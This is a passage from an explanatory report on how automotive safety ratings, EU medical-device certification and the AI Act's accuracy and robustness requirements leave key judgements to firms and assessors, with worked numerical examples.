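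Several differences from the pod workshop could explain this. The engineers had trained on the same examples, and they did not have to guess the speeds. They were also reviewing other engineers' completed assessments, and it is easier to accept an existing rating than to arrive at the same one independently. The 90% covers written descriptions as well as ratings. It is also raw agreement, and because many of the cases are QM, two reviewers would often agree on the ASIL by chance.

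Wu and colleagues then asked nine language models to rate cases from the collection. The most accurate model matched the engineers' ASIL in 53% of cases. On a measure that gives rare and common ratings equal weight, the best score was 0.26 out of 1. Controllability was the main source of error. When the researchers asked the models to write out their reasoning first, the models wrongly rated 41% of ASIL A to C cases as QM, up from 15%. The test included GPT-5.5, but developers have since released stronger models, so these figures may be out of date.

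In one of the errors, the model differed from the engineers on a single class. A car is slowing down at 40 km/h towards a junction when a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 metres ahead. The engineers chose S3, E4 and C1, which gives ASIL B. The model agreed on severity and exposure but chose C3 for controllability, which gives ASIL D. Wu and colleagues count this as the model's mistake, because the distance leaves the driver time to react. They may well be right, but C1 means that at least 99% of drivers would avoid the collision even though their own car is pushing forward as they try to slow it. The engineers' rating is also a judgement, and the benchmark measures whether models agree with it.

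### What changes when the car has no driver

Controllability depends mainly on what a driver can do. For a driverless car, an engineer has to consider instead what pedestrians, other drivers or a passenger with an emergency button could do. Suppose a fault has severity S3, exposure E4 and, with an attentive driver, controllability C1. If nobody can intervene in the driverless version, controllability becomes C3 and the rating rises from ASIL B to ASIL D.

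AI can also cause harm without malfunctioning, as when a camera system works as designed but misses a pedestrian in poor light. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, while a separate standard, ISO 21448, covers such shortcomings and foreseeable misuse. Under ISO 21448, engineers again judge severity and controllability, but they don't derive an ASIL. If they rate both above zero, they must assess the remaining risk against an acceptance criterion.

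The firm has latitude in choosing that criterion. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) lists four principles behind such criteria. One requires the new system to be at least as good as what it replaces, and another requires the risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. A system slightly safer than a human driver could meet the first requirement but fail the second if a cheap extra sensor would make it safer still.

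Abbaspour and colleagues, who work at the chip company Qualcomm, use hands-off driving to show how a QM rating can mislead. Their system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. On a road that runs close to a motorway, its AI perception may mistake one for the other and offer the function where the system can't handle the road. They rated this S2, E2 and C2, a total of 6, which gives QM. They also explain the rating by saying that the driver is responsible for using the function only on suitable roads. But drivers may not know which roads are suitable, and the same S2 and C2 ratings trigger a risk assessment under ISO 21448. A firm that took QM to mean "harmless" would miss the problem.

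The hands-off example is constructed, and its rating is only one class away from ASIL A. Another team could defend E3 in a region where many ordinary roads run beside motorways.

To address the hazard, Abbaspour and colleagues derive numerical requirements for the perception software. It must judge correctly at least 99% of the time whether the car is on a suitable road, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. It must also compute a confidence score at least five times a second. If each score counts as a classification, then at five a second there are 180,000 classifications in ten hours, and 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors, while the ten-hour limit allows one. The numbers are only a proof of concept, but they show that a numerical requirement can still be read in different ways if it does not define what to count.

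### An ASIL for machine learning

Once engineers have given a function an ASIL, they have to develop it with the corresponding rigour, but with machine learning it is often unclear how. Many of the methods in ISO 26262 compare software with a specification, and nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like. Salay and Czarnecki worked out how many methods remain usable, weighting each by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods are unusable. With a specification but a model that people can't interpret, three quarters of the verification methods are unusable, while testing is almost unaffected.

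ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, a type of document it can issue faster than a full standard. The introduction states that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" for achieving an acceptably low risk, because AI has so many uses and changes so fast. The document concentrates on principles for building a safety argument for each project. It leaves hazard and risk analysis to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, so it does not make the original risk rating more consistent.

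The standard also does not define how a machine learning system meets an ASIL, according to *Safety Integrity of Machine Learning in Automotive Software* (2025), a paper from Volkswagen's software company, CARIAD. Two CARIAD specialists have devised their own method. They add three phases to development, for preparing data, training the model and deploying it, and define properties such as robustness for the output of each phase. They then grade test methods by how effectively the tests establish those properties. A system can achieve a higher ASIL if its tests are more effective.

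Development teams at Volkswagen already use the method, and it may be a good one. But another carmaker could grade the same tests differently and claim a different ASIL for the same model. ISO/PAS 8800 has no scale that an assessor could use to compare the two claims.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) identifies another gap between the documents. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that somebody has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for the AI component, such as error rates. The paper argues that nobody has done this for Level 3 systems, which drive the car in certain conditions and ask the driver to take over when necessary. The firm then has to derive the targets itself before it can apply ISO/PAS 8800.

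Simpler systems raise fewer of these problems. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applied ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to an AI system that estimates how much charge is left in a battery. ISO 21448 was unnecessary because the system has no complex sensors. The first step was to decide which document covers each part. For example, ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI model, and ISO 26262 covers the non-AI elements. For language models in vehicles, however, *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) found the solutions available for ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete. ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, or whether a model's behaviour fits human intentions.

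### What firms say they do

Many firms may not yet use ISO/PAS 8800 enough to disagree over it. For their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) interviewed 18 people, most of them safety engineers or researchers. Some had heard of the document or read it, but their organisations generally had no formal process for following it. One interviewee expected its requirements to change in later versions, which gives firms a reason to wait.

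The interviews also covered ISO 26262, for which firms have had much longer to develop habits. One participant said it was fairly common for teams to write the software before doing the hazard analysis. At that stage, a higher risk rating could mean redoing finished work, so the financial pressure to assign a low one is probably stronger than at the start.

Another participant said that nobody fulfils one requirement for software analysis, "even though everybody claims here, we are ISO 26262 compliant". The participant also thought it made no sense to compile a full safety argument for each of thousands of software updates, and said that auditors are usually reasonable about this, so firms show evidence that they are "doing some job". This is one person's account, and the thesis does not compare it with audit files. If it is accurate, the auditors have settled on a shared reading of the standard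 more lenient than its text.

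## Do notified bodies ask for the same evidence for the same medical device?

They often don't, though the evidence so far is limited. When researchers described one hypothetical surgical device to reviewers from eight notified bodies, some would have accepted laboratory tests and others wanted data from patients. Notified bodies also report very different rejection rates, but this may be because they receive different applications. With AI software, the variation can start before a notified body is involved, because firms have placed similar products in different risk classes.

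### What the law asks for

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, formally *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), replaced a set of older Directives in May 2021, after scandals over breast and hip implants. It sorts devices into four classes of rising risk: I, IIa, IIb and III. Article 61 requires a manufacturer to use "clinical data providing sufficient clinical evidence" to confirm that its device is safe and performs as intended. The manufacturer specifies and justifies how much evidence is needed, and the notified body decides whether it agrees.

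The Regulation does define clinical data. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) explain in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* that the data must come from clinical investigations (studies in patients), peer-reviewed literature or surveillance after sale, and must concern the device itself or an equivalent one. A firm with a new infusion pump can't count decades of hospital experience with other infusion pumps as clinical data, although it may use that experience to describe the "state of the art" against which the notified body weighs the pump's risks and benefits. Since a new device has no record of use, the firm can get clinical data on the device itself before sale only by running a clinical investigation.

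"Sufficient" has no such definition. Fraser, Buccheri and colleagues (2025), in *Recommended methodologies for clinical investigations of high-risk medical devices*, report that common specifications were supposed to supply the detail but that nobody has developed them. The nearest substitute is MDCG 2020-6, a guidance document from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which represents the member states. It is not legally binding and deals with devices that firms already sold under the old Directives. It ranks clinical evidence in 12 levels, the highest being "results of high-quality clinical investigations". Fraser and colleagues call this circular because a reader still needs to know what makes an investigation high-quality.

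The size of a study depends heavily on which outcome the firm chooses to measure. Fraser and colleagues cite an expert group's figures for coronary stents, the small tubes that hold heart arteries open. A study of a stand-in outcome, such as whether the artery stays open on a scan, might need 150 to 300 patients. A study of outcomes that patients notice, such as heart attacks, would typically need 1,500 to 3,000. A manufacturer and a reviewer who disagree about which outcome is sufficient can therefore differ tenfold on how many patients the study needs.

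Notified bodies may also disagree about what result the study has to show. Many trials aim to show only that a new device is not much worse than an existing one, and the people who design the trial choose how much worse it can be, which is called the margin. Suppose an existing implant fails in 10% of patients. With a margin of nine percentage points, which one review found to be typical of drug trials, a firm could claim success even if its data were compatible with a failure rate of almost 19%. Fraser and colleagues recommend limiting the margin to 15% of the existing device's failure rate, which would lower the ceiling to 11.5%, but the Regulation sets neither limit.

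A manufacturer can avoid running its own investigation by showing that its device is equivalent to another and using that device's data. Annex XIV of the Regulation requires the manufacturer to compare the two devices' technical, biological and clinical characteristics and show that there is no "clinically significant difference" in safety and performance. Significance is again a matter of judgement. For implantable and class III devices, *Clinical Evaluation and Clinical Investigations* (2017), the relevant chapter of the Regulation, also requires a contract that gives the manufacturer full and continuing access to the other firm's technical documentation. Such a contract is hard to get because the other firm is usually a competitor. None of the 68 manufacturers that Kearney and McDermott (2023) surveyed for *The Challenges for Manufacturers of the Increased Clinical Evaluation* had one.

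The last route, Article 61(10), is for lower-risk devices and relies on non-clinical data alone, such as bench tests. The manufacturer has to justify why clinical data are not appropriate, based on its risk management, how the device interacts with the body, the intended clinical performance and its claims about the device. But the article doesn't specify which findings on those four points would be enough. BSI, a notified body, says the route is for "exceptional cases" and acknowledges uncertainty about what data class IIa and non-implantable class IIb devices need.

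### Eight reviewers and one insufflator

Oltmanns, D'Agosto and Spitzenberger (2025), in *"Appropriateness" of Clinical Data Under Regulation (EU) 2017/745*, tested how reviewers apply these provisions to a single case. The case was a fictional laparoscopic insufflator, a machine that pumps carbon dioxide into the abdomen to give surgeons room for keyhole surgery. It was a new class IIb device, but hospitals have used this kind of machine for decades.

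The researchers planned a clinical evaluation of the device that included no clinical investigation. They argued that the device's main benefit was indirect, because the device makes an operation possible but does not treat the patient. They also listed three benefits of insufflators in general, including a lower risk of hypothermia because the machine heats the gas. They summarised what doctors know about the safety of such devices, described laboratory tests that simulate contact between the device and the body, and proposed a survey of users after the product went on sale.

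Reviewers from eight notified bodies in four member states read the plan and then discussed it in an interview. The interviewer summarised the answers and sent them to each reviewer for clarification. The reviewers wanted the following evidence before the device could go on sale.

| Evidence wanted before sale | Reviewers |
|---|---:|
| Non-clinical data would be adequate | 2 |
| Clinical data preferred, but non-clinical data alone might do in some circumstances | 2 |
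| Clinical data needed, but data from the same general kind of device might do | 1 |
| Clear preference for data from an equivalent device | 1 |
| Strong need for clinical data, but data from an equivalent device might do in some circumstances | 2 |

None of the eight insisted on a clinical investigation. The difference could still be expensive for a manufacturer that can't get data from an equivalent device, because it would have to run an investigation to satisfy the stricter reviewers. The reviewer who would have accepted data from the same kind of device admitted that this was hard to justify under the Regulation.

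Oltmanns and colleagues had planned to approach every notified body designated under the Regulation. They stopped after eight because the answers already showed no common understanding of how to apply the requirements to this device. Stopping there was a reasonable way to show that reviewers disagree, but it makes the study a poor measure of how much they disagree. The researchers would presumably have continued if the first eight had agreed, so the decision to stop depended on the result, and the next 20 reviewers might have agreed more or less than these did. Each body was also represented by only one reviewer, whose answers may reflect a personal opinion rather than the body's policy.

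### Where the reviewers parted

Much of the disagreement seems to come from the manufacturer's claims. In a webinar that Oltmanns and colleagues cite, BSI said a firm must provide clinical data as soon as it makes a clinical claim. All eight reviewers followed this fairly literal reading, but they differed over what counts as a clinical claim or benefit. For the heated gas, one reviewer could treat "reduces the risk of hypothermia" as a claim that needs patient data, while another could treat it as a known property of every insufflator that heats its gas and ask only for proof that this one reaches the right temperature.

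The reviewers also drew opposite conclusions from the need for follow-up. Every reviewer who would accept non-clinical data before sale also required the firm to collect clinical data afterwards. Another reviewer gave the need for follow-up as one reason for rejecting the non-clinical route. Both positions are defensible. A firm that can gather clinical data later may not need them at the start, but if the data are worth gathering, it is odd to call them inappropriate for the device.

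The reviewers agreed more closely on what the follow-up should be. Six thought a survey that collected data case by case would be adequate, though three stressed its statistical design and the need to include all relevant patient groups. One would have accepted something more general, and one wanted a proper study if there had been no investigation before sale.

MDCG 2020-6 did little to reduce the reviewers' disagreement. It describes "well-established technology", for which a firm may need less evidence, and lists the features that such devices share. Half the reviewers thought the insufflator had those features, and the other half thought it did not because it was new to the market, had a complex design, or both. This disagreement may not have affected the outcome, since the six reviewers who discussed the scope of the guidance agreed that it covers only devices already sold under the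 old law. The Regulation has its own list of well-established technologies, and all eight reviewers agreed that the insufflator was not on it.

More surprisingly, the quality of the laboratory tests seemed to play no part in the decision. Some reviewers asked which standards the tests followed but avoided discussing them further. One reviewer can accept bench tests and another reject them without either having assessed how well the tests represent a human body.

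Oltmanns and colleagues also ran a small online survey. Eleven people from notified bodies answered its first question, on which types of data they saw in use, but only six answered the questions about non-clinical data. Nearly all six considered general bench testing appropriate, compared with fewer than half of the 20 manufacturers. Six people are too few to represent notified bodies. The researchers add that the terms for such tests are not standardised, so respondents may have understood the options differently.

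### What the reviewers would want without the Regulation

At the end, the interviewer asked the reviewers to ignore the Regulation and use common sense, drawing on their experience as physicians, veterinarians or biologists. Only one now wanted clinical data from the device itself. Another wanted data from an equivalent device but would have counted any device of the same general kind as equivalent. The other six were content with non-clinical data, given how much doctors already know about insufflators.

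Under the Regulation, five of the eight reviewers were at least open to approval without clinical data from the insufflator or an equivalent device, and three were not, so 13 of the 28 possible pairs of reviewers (46%) agreed. With the Regulation set aside, the split was seven to one, and 21 of the 28 pairs (75%) agreed. The seven include the reviewer who would accept any similar device. These percentages only summarize interviews with eight people about one device.

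The change suggests that the reviewers disagreed much more about the law than about the medicine. Oltmanns and colleagues point to a likely cause. The most important fact about the insufflator is that similar machines have been in use for decades, but familiarity is not among the four considerations in Article 61(10). A reviewer who reads the article literally has to treat a small variation on a standard machine like an entirely new treatment. One who finds this absurd may look for a way round it, such as taking a generous view of what counts as a clinical claim.

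The question was leading, however, because asking people for their common sense invites them to call the formal rule excessive. The interviewer also usually represents manufacturers in their dealings with regulators, which Oltmanns and colleagues acknowledge as a possible bias. Finally, the reviewers had nothing at stake. A notified body that approves a real device may have to defend its decision to the national authority that supervises it, so its reviewers may be more cautious.

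The study also does not show which answer was correct. That would require something like injury records for devices approved on bench tests alone.

### Certificates, rejections and conditions

Another approach is to look at what notified bodies have decided. CORE-MD, an EU-funded research project on evidence for medical devices, surveyed them about high-risk devices (class III devices and class IIb implants). *Survey of Notified Bodies reveals very limited use of conditional certification* (Dobrzynska, Rejon-Parrilla and colleagues, 2025) reports the results, which cover August 2012 to May 2021, when the old Directives still applied. Of the 40 notified bodies that received the survey, 13 answered, and 11 of those could give figures for certificates and rejections.

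Together they had issued about 2,600 certificates and rejected 327 applications, or 11% of the total. The five that had issued the most certificates differed widely. (The numbers in the first column are only labels.)

| Notified body | Issued | Rejected | Share rejected | Issued with conditions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | about 1,000 | 200 | 17% | 25 |
| 12 | 563 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 11 | 441 | 75 | 15% | 4 |
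| 1 | 305 | 35 | 10% | 0 |
| 10 | 118 | 5 | 4% | 0 |

Luck can't explain the row with no rejections. If a notified body rejected 11% of applications on average, the chance of it approving 563 consecutive applications would be practically zero. Luck matters more for the smaller bodies. One had issued 14 certificates and rejected no applications, which would happen about one time in five at the same rate.

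A notified body's rejection rate depends on the quality of the applications it receives as well as on its strictness, so these figures don't show that body 12 is lenient or body 3 strict. Suppose two bodies apply the same standard and each receives 600 applications. One works mainly for experienced manufacturers, and 6 of its applications are weak. The other attracts many start-ups, and 100 of its applications are weak. If both reject every weak application and no others, their rejection rates are 1% and 17%. Now suppose a third body also receives 600 applications, of which 200 are weak, and it misses half of the weak ones. It has the same rejection rate as the second body but approves 100 devices that the second would have refused.

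Withdrawals could also affect the count. A firm that expects to fail may withdraw before the notified body formally decides, and bodies may differ in how often this happens or whether they record it as a rejection. Some of the figures are also estimates. To separate strictness from the mix of applicants, researchers would have to give several bodies the same files, as Oltmanns and colleagues did with a single plan.

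The bodies also differed in whether they attached conditions to certificates. Under the Directives, a notified body could approve a device for a narrower purpose than the manufacturer wanted, or require further studies after sale. Only three of the 13 had ever done so, on 32 certificates in total. One had approved three novel implants (a glucose sensor, a leadless pacemaker and a radioactive seed for treating cancer) on condition that every implant was recorded in a registry and that the manufacturer ran a follow-up study and reported on safety and performance every three months. Based on the follow-up studies, the body cancelled one certificate and lifted the restrictions on another, while the study of the third device continued.

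Dobrzynska and colleagues suggest that other notified bodies may simply reject applications of this kind. If so, the same file could earn a conditional certificate from one body and a refusal from another, even though both judged the evidence the same way. A body that never attaches conditions may also approve such devices outright. The survey can't show which is more common, or how the 27 bodies that didn't answer behave. Of those 27, 23 gave no reason for not taking part.

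### What firms and notified bodies say

People involved in certification have often seen assessors disagree, although interviews can't measure that disagreement either. Baines, Hoogendoorn and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Medical Device Certification*, interviewed 22 people in the UK and the EU, including three from notified bodies, ten from device developers and five consultants. Many participants, including some from notified bodies, reported significant variation in interpretation both within and between notified bodies. An investor said that "you talk to different people, you get different answers". Asked how much clinical evidence is sufficient, one consultant said "no one knows", and someone from a notified body said that it depends, often on the device's class or intended purpose.

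Variation within a notified body is harder for a firm to deal with than variation between bodies. A manufacturer could learn a body's interpretation and prepare the right evidence for its next product if that interpretation were settled, but past experience may not help when it depends on which employee reviews the file. Two consultants also said that a firm can do little about an interpretation it thinks is wrong, with one saying, "As a manufacturer, you always lose."

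In Kearney and McDermott's survey, about 46% of the manufacturers of high-risk devices and 40% of the others reported inconsistencies in how much clinical data different notified bodies accepted. These figures could be too low, because a firm that has used only one notified body has nothing to compare. They could also be too high, because a firm may attribute to notified bodies a difference that was really between its products, and the survey did not examine the files.

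General wording and translation may contribute to differences between notified bodies. Han, Ceross and Bergmann (2023) interviewed 28 regulatory specialists for *Uncovering Regulatory Affairs Complexity in Medical Products*. The specialists complained that legal language is too general to apply easily to a specific device. Some added that translating EU rules into many languages can produce different interpretations of the same text.

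Firms also find it hard to learn how a notified body interprets the requirements before they have paid for the evidence. EU rules prohibit notified bodies from advising manufacturers on which study designs they would probably accept, and Fraser and colleagues think this makes decisions less predictable. Two notified-body participants in Baines and colleagues' study wanted to keep the ban because it protects their independence. Oltmanns and colleagues advise firms to raise the subject after signing a contract with a notified body, but by then a firm may have already designed its studies.

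Outsiders can't learn from earlier decisions either, because notified bodies' assessment reports on clinical evidence are confidential. One notified body may have worked out sensible criteria for insufflators, but other notified bodies can't read them.

### Similar AI software in different risk classes

Class I devices generally need no notified body, so a manufacturer that can argue its AI product is class I can avoid outside review. An investor told Baines and colleagues that unclear rules can be an advantage because "you can build your own story that it's a class I device".

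Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, collected information on 100 AI products with a CE mark that help radiologists interpret images. They found 53 in class IIa and 32 in class I, and could not determine the class of the other 15. They noticed similar products in different classes, for example among software for detecting blockages in large blood vessels, finding abnormalities on chest X-rays and measuring regions of the brain. A hospital could have compared two such products without realising that a notified body had assessed only one of them.

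The researchers mention these differences in passing. They don't count the mismatched products or compare their exact purposes, so some of the products may have been less alike than they seemed. In a follow-up with the same main title, Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) found peer-reviewed studies for 66% of 173 products, up from 36% in the earlier review. But the evidence that firms submit for certification is not public, so outsiders can't compare it.

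The first review recorded the products' status as of September 2020, when the old Directive still applied. The Regulation has a separate provision for software, Rule 11, which Niemiec quotes in *Will the EU Medical Device Regulation help to improve the safety* (2022). Software that provides "information which is used to take decisions with diagnosis or therapeutic purposes" is in class IIa, with two exceptions:

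- If those decisions may cause death or an irreversible deterioration in someone's health, the software is in class III.
- If they may cause a serious deterioration or a surgical intervention, it is in class IIb.

A firm can influence the result by how it describes the product. The class depends on the intended use, which the manufacturer defines, and not on the technology. Suppose two firms sell the same program for finding a collapsed lung on an X-ray. One says it detects collapsed lungs. The other says it moves urgent images to the front of the radiologist's queue, and that the radiologist will read every image anyway. A missed case looks much more dangerous under the first description.

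The exceptions in Rule 11 can also be read in different ways. They depend on the harm a decision "may cause" but not on how likely that harm is, whereas an ASIL also reflects exposure and controllability. Read literally, the class III exception could cover almost any diagnostic software, because nearly every missed diagnosis could be fatal. A reader who considers only reasonably likely outcomes would put much of that software in class IIa. *Clinical Decision Support and New Regulatory Frameworks for Medical Devices* gives the example of a program that warns doctors about drug interactions. A missed warning may be harmless or fatal, so the program could be in class IIa, IIb or III, depending on how its developers describe it and how the notified body judges that description.

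The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2025) is meant to help with such cases, but, like MDCG 2020-6, it is not legally binding.

Rule 11 has probably raised the class of most radiology AI. In *One year of MDR* (May 2022), van Leeuwen found that about a third of 198 products were still on the market as class I devices under the old Directive, and expected all of them to move to class IIa. Antonissen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2026), in *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening*, examined 16 products that analyse lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. Their review suggests that the differences in classification are now between higher classes.

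| Law under which the product was certified | Class I | Class IIa | Class IIb |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old Directive | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Medical Device Regulation | 0 | 3 | 7 |

The ten products certified under the Regulation were divided between classes IIa and IIb, with none in class I. This split alone doesn't prove that notified bodies treated equal products differently, because the products' functions vary. Of the full 16, 14 detect and measure the main types of nodule, 12 track growth and 9 estimate the risk of cancer. An estimate of cancer risk might well justify a higher class than a measurement. Showing inconsistency would require comparing products with the same functions and reading how each firm described its product's purpose.

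Those descriptions are often poor. In *How AI should be used in radiology* (2024), van Leeuwen, Hedderich and colleagues collected intended-use statements for 139 AI products and checked them for six items that international standards recommend, such as the medical condition, the patients and the user. Only seven contained all six, and 29 mentioned the patient population. The statements came from the vendors, so the files that notified bodies see may be more complete.

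In 13 cases, a disclaimer contradicted the product's own claims. One chest X-ray product lists suspected findings and marks where they are, but carries a disclaimer that it is not a diagnostic device. The study doesn't examine why firms write such disclaimers, and some may want to limit their liability. But a reviewer who relies on the disclaimer could choose a lower class than one who relies on the claim.

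A device's class also affects whether the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply. According to Freyer and colleagues, these requirements cover AI devices that need a notified body, usually those in class IIa or above, so a firm that can justify class I avoids both the requirements and the outside assessment. The Commission's proposed reform of the Regulation would make class I the default for software. Freyer and colleagues expect few products to stay in that class, but they warn that the proposal would move the vague distinction between software that informs treatment and software that drives it to the boundary of class I, where a mistake matters more.

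## How much do the AI Act and its standards leave to the provider?

Under the AI Act, the provider decides most of what makes a high-risk system good enough, including which errors matter, how many are tolerable and what conditions the system has to withstand. The only harmonised standard in force covers how a provider organises its work. Standards on other subjects are still in draft, and their published descriptions suggest that they will mostly regulate how the provider makes these decisions while leaving the decisions themselves to the provider.

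### The open terms in four articles

Most of the latitude comes from Articles 9, 10, 14 and 15. The table lists their main open terms and some of the decisions these leave to the provider.

| Article | Open terms | What the provider decides |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | "reasonably foreseeable" risks and misuse; remaining risk "judged to be acceptable" | Which misuses to plan for; how severe each harm is; which risks to accept |
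| 10, data | "sufficiently representative"; free of errors "to the best extent possible" | Which people the data should represent; how many from each group; how many wrong labels to tolerate; which biases to look for |
| 14, human oversight | "effectively overseen"; measures "commensurate with the risks" | What the supervisor sees; how the supervisor can intervene; how much training the supervisor needs |
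| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | "appropriate level"; "as resilient as possible" | Which metrics to use; where to set the thresholds; which disturbances and attackers to test against |

Article 9 doesn't specify who judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under internal control, the provider makes that judgment. For a CV sorter, the harm is usually a lost job opportunity, so the provider has to decide how bad it is for a qualified nurse to miss an interview and how often that can be allowed to happen.

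The same article does require the provider to define its metrics and thresholds before it tests the system, so it can't see a result of 91% and then claim that the target was 90%. But a provider usually knows roughly how well its system performs from informal tests during development, and it can set the target accordingly.

"Sufficiently representative" has at least two sensible readings. Suppose 8% of the nurses who apply to a hospital trained abroad. A test sample of 1,000 applications with the same mix contains 80 of them. If the program's decisions match the recruiters' on 73 of those 80 (91%), the 95% confidence interval is roughly 83% to 96%. One assessor could accept the sample because its proportions match those of the real applicants. Another could ask for several hundred foreign-trained nurses, because 80 are too few to show whether the program treats them worse than the others.

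Article 14 raises a similar problem. A recruiter with an hour to review a ranking of 400 applicants has nine seconds for each. Even if the recruiter can overrule the program every time, one assessor could call this effective oversight and another a formality. The article also includes a rare numerical requirement that at least two people separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some uses by police and border authorities. The number of people is easy to check, but both must also have the "necessary competence".

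Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that the legal requirements in EU product law should be precise enough for providers and authorities to assess compliance even where no standard exists. They think this is much harder for the accuracy of an AI system than for machinery or lifts, because the right level of accuracy depends on the use and on which errors people are willing to accept.

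### The choices behind an accuracy figure

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues divide the accuracy assessment into four choices: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on and where to set the threshold. They call these choices "techno-normative" because each is partly technical but also affects which errors, and so whose interests, count for more.

Their example is a skin cancer app whose provider claims it detects melanoma with 99.8% accuracy. If 2 people in 1,000 have melanoma, an app that gives everyone a negative result is also 99.8% accurate.

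To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a model reads 10,000 medical scans, 500 of which show disease. It finds 400 of these and raises 300 false alarms, so it is right about 9,600 scans and its accuracy is 96%. Its sensitivity, the share of diseased scans it finds, is 80%. A model that never raised an alarm would have an accuracy of 95% and a sensitivity of zero.

Suppose the firm can adjust the model to raise alarms more readily, so that it finds 450 of the 500 but raises 1,300 false alarms. Sensitivity rises to 90%, while accuracy falls to 86.5%. The new version misses 50 fewer patients but raises 1,000 more false alarms, so it is better if missing one patient is worse than raising 20 false alarms. Most people would probably accept that trade-off for an aggressive cancer, but they might not for a slow condition that a doctor would notice at the next visit.

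The scans don't show how many false alarms should count as much as one missed disease. Plain accuracy gives both kinds of error the same weight, so a firm that relies on it has in effect decided, perhaps without noticing, that a missed disease is no worse than a false alarm.

Machine-learning research offers little help with the threshold. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that researchers mostly test models to compare them with one another, and a model can outperform all the others and still miss too many patients for clinical use. They worry that providers will fall back on such comparisons to show compliance.

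Annex IV of the Act requires the provider's technical documentation to list the metrics, justify why they suit the system, and state the expected accuracy overall and for relevant groups of people. An assessor can then challenge the justification. But the provider also decides which groups are relevant, and it can give a justification that is true but doesn't support its choice of metric. For example, accuracy may well be the most common metric in the field, but that is no reason to use it for a system that tests for a disease only 5% of patients have.

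### Robust in what respect, and against what

Robustness adds another set of choices. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) start from the common idea that a model is robust when small changes in its input cause only small changes in its output. They argue that an assessor cannot test this until someone has specified which output should stay stable ("robustness of what"), which changes it should withstand ("robustness to what") and how much deviation is tolerable.

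The first depends on what the system is for. A video filter for children should almost never let a harmful video through, even if it blocks some harmless ones. A shop that wants to catch most shoplifters may accept more false alerts. If the input deteriorates, the filter's provider should therefore worry most about missed harmful videos, and the shop about missed thieves.

The changes to test against also vary. Tamponi and colleagues distinguish natural disturbances, such as noise in an image, from adversarial ones, in which someone alters the input to mislead the model. Such attacks matter a great deal for a self-driving car but may be irrelevant to an epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus. For a system that reads CT scans, the relevant changes may include a different scanner, a larger patient or a lower dose of radiation.

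Suppose the hospital's scans become noisy. The original model now finds 325 of the 500 diseased cases and still raises 300 false alarms.

| Measure | Clean scans | Noisy scans | Change in percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 96% | 95.25% | −0.75 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 65% | −15 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 57% | 52% | −5 |

The model is robust if the provider's rule is that accuracy may fall by at most one point, but not if the rule is that sensitivity may fall by at most five points. One point of accuracy is 100 scans, so if false alarms stay the same, the first rule would allow the model to miss another 100 patients, while the second would allow 25.

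The mix of patients can reverse the result even if the provider keeps the first rule. Suppose the provider had tested 500 diseased and 500 healthy scans, with each group's error rates unchanged. Accuracy would be about 88% on clean scans and 81% on noisy ones, a drop of more than seven points, and the model would fail. A sample with 5% disease resembles a screening programme and one with 50% is closer to a specialist clinic, so a provider that sells to both could defend either sample.

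The result also depends on the amount of noise. If the provider tested with milder noise and the model found 380 cases, sensitivity would fall by only four points and the model would pass under both rules.

Accuracy and robustness can also conflict. Tamponi and colleagues cite research on batch normalisation, a common training technique that improves accuracy but makes some models more vulnerable to attack. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of both but sets no rule for how much of one a provider may give up for the other.

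European standards bodies have adopted one international technical report on robustness, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, which covers only neural networks. Tamponi and colleagues call it highly generic. The report describes robustness as an AI system's ability to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances. No real system could meet that description if it is read literally.

The requirement still has some use, because an assessor can reject a file in which the provider calls a model "robust" without naming a metric, a disturbance and a tolerance. A standard for all sectors could require every provider to state all three, so that assessors would at least be judging the same claim. They might still disagree about whether a 15-point fall in sensitivity is tolerable.

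### What EN 18286 settles

The quality management standard, EN 18286:2026, gained its citation in October 2026. According to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026), it is primarily for organisations in any sector that sell high-risk AI systems or put them into service.

The standard supports Article 17 of the Act, which lists the elements of a quality management system. The provider needs written procedures for designing the system, testing it before, during and after development, managing data, and monitoring the product once it is on sale. It also has to report serious incidents, keep records and define which managers and staff are responsible for what. All of this should be proportionate to the organisation's size, so a start-up can justify a much shorter test procedure than a large software company.

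An older international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, also covers AI management. The European Commission asked for a new one because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 don't match those of the quality management system that the Act requires. A provider with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may already have done much of the required work, but the certificate does not give it the presumption of conformity.

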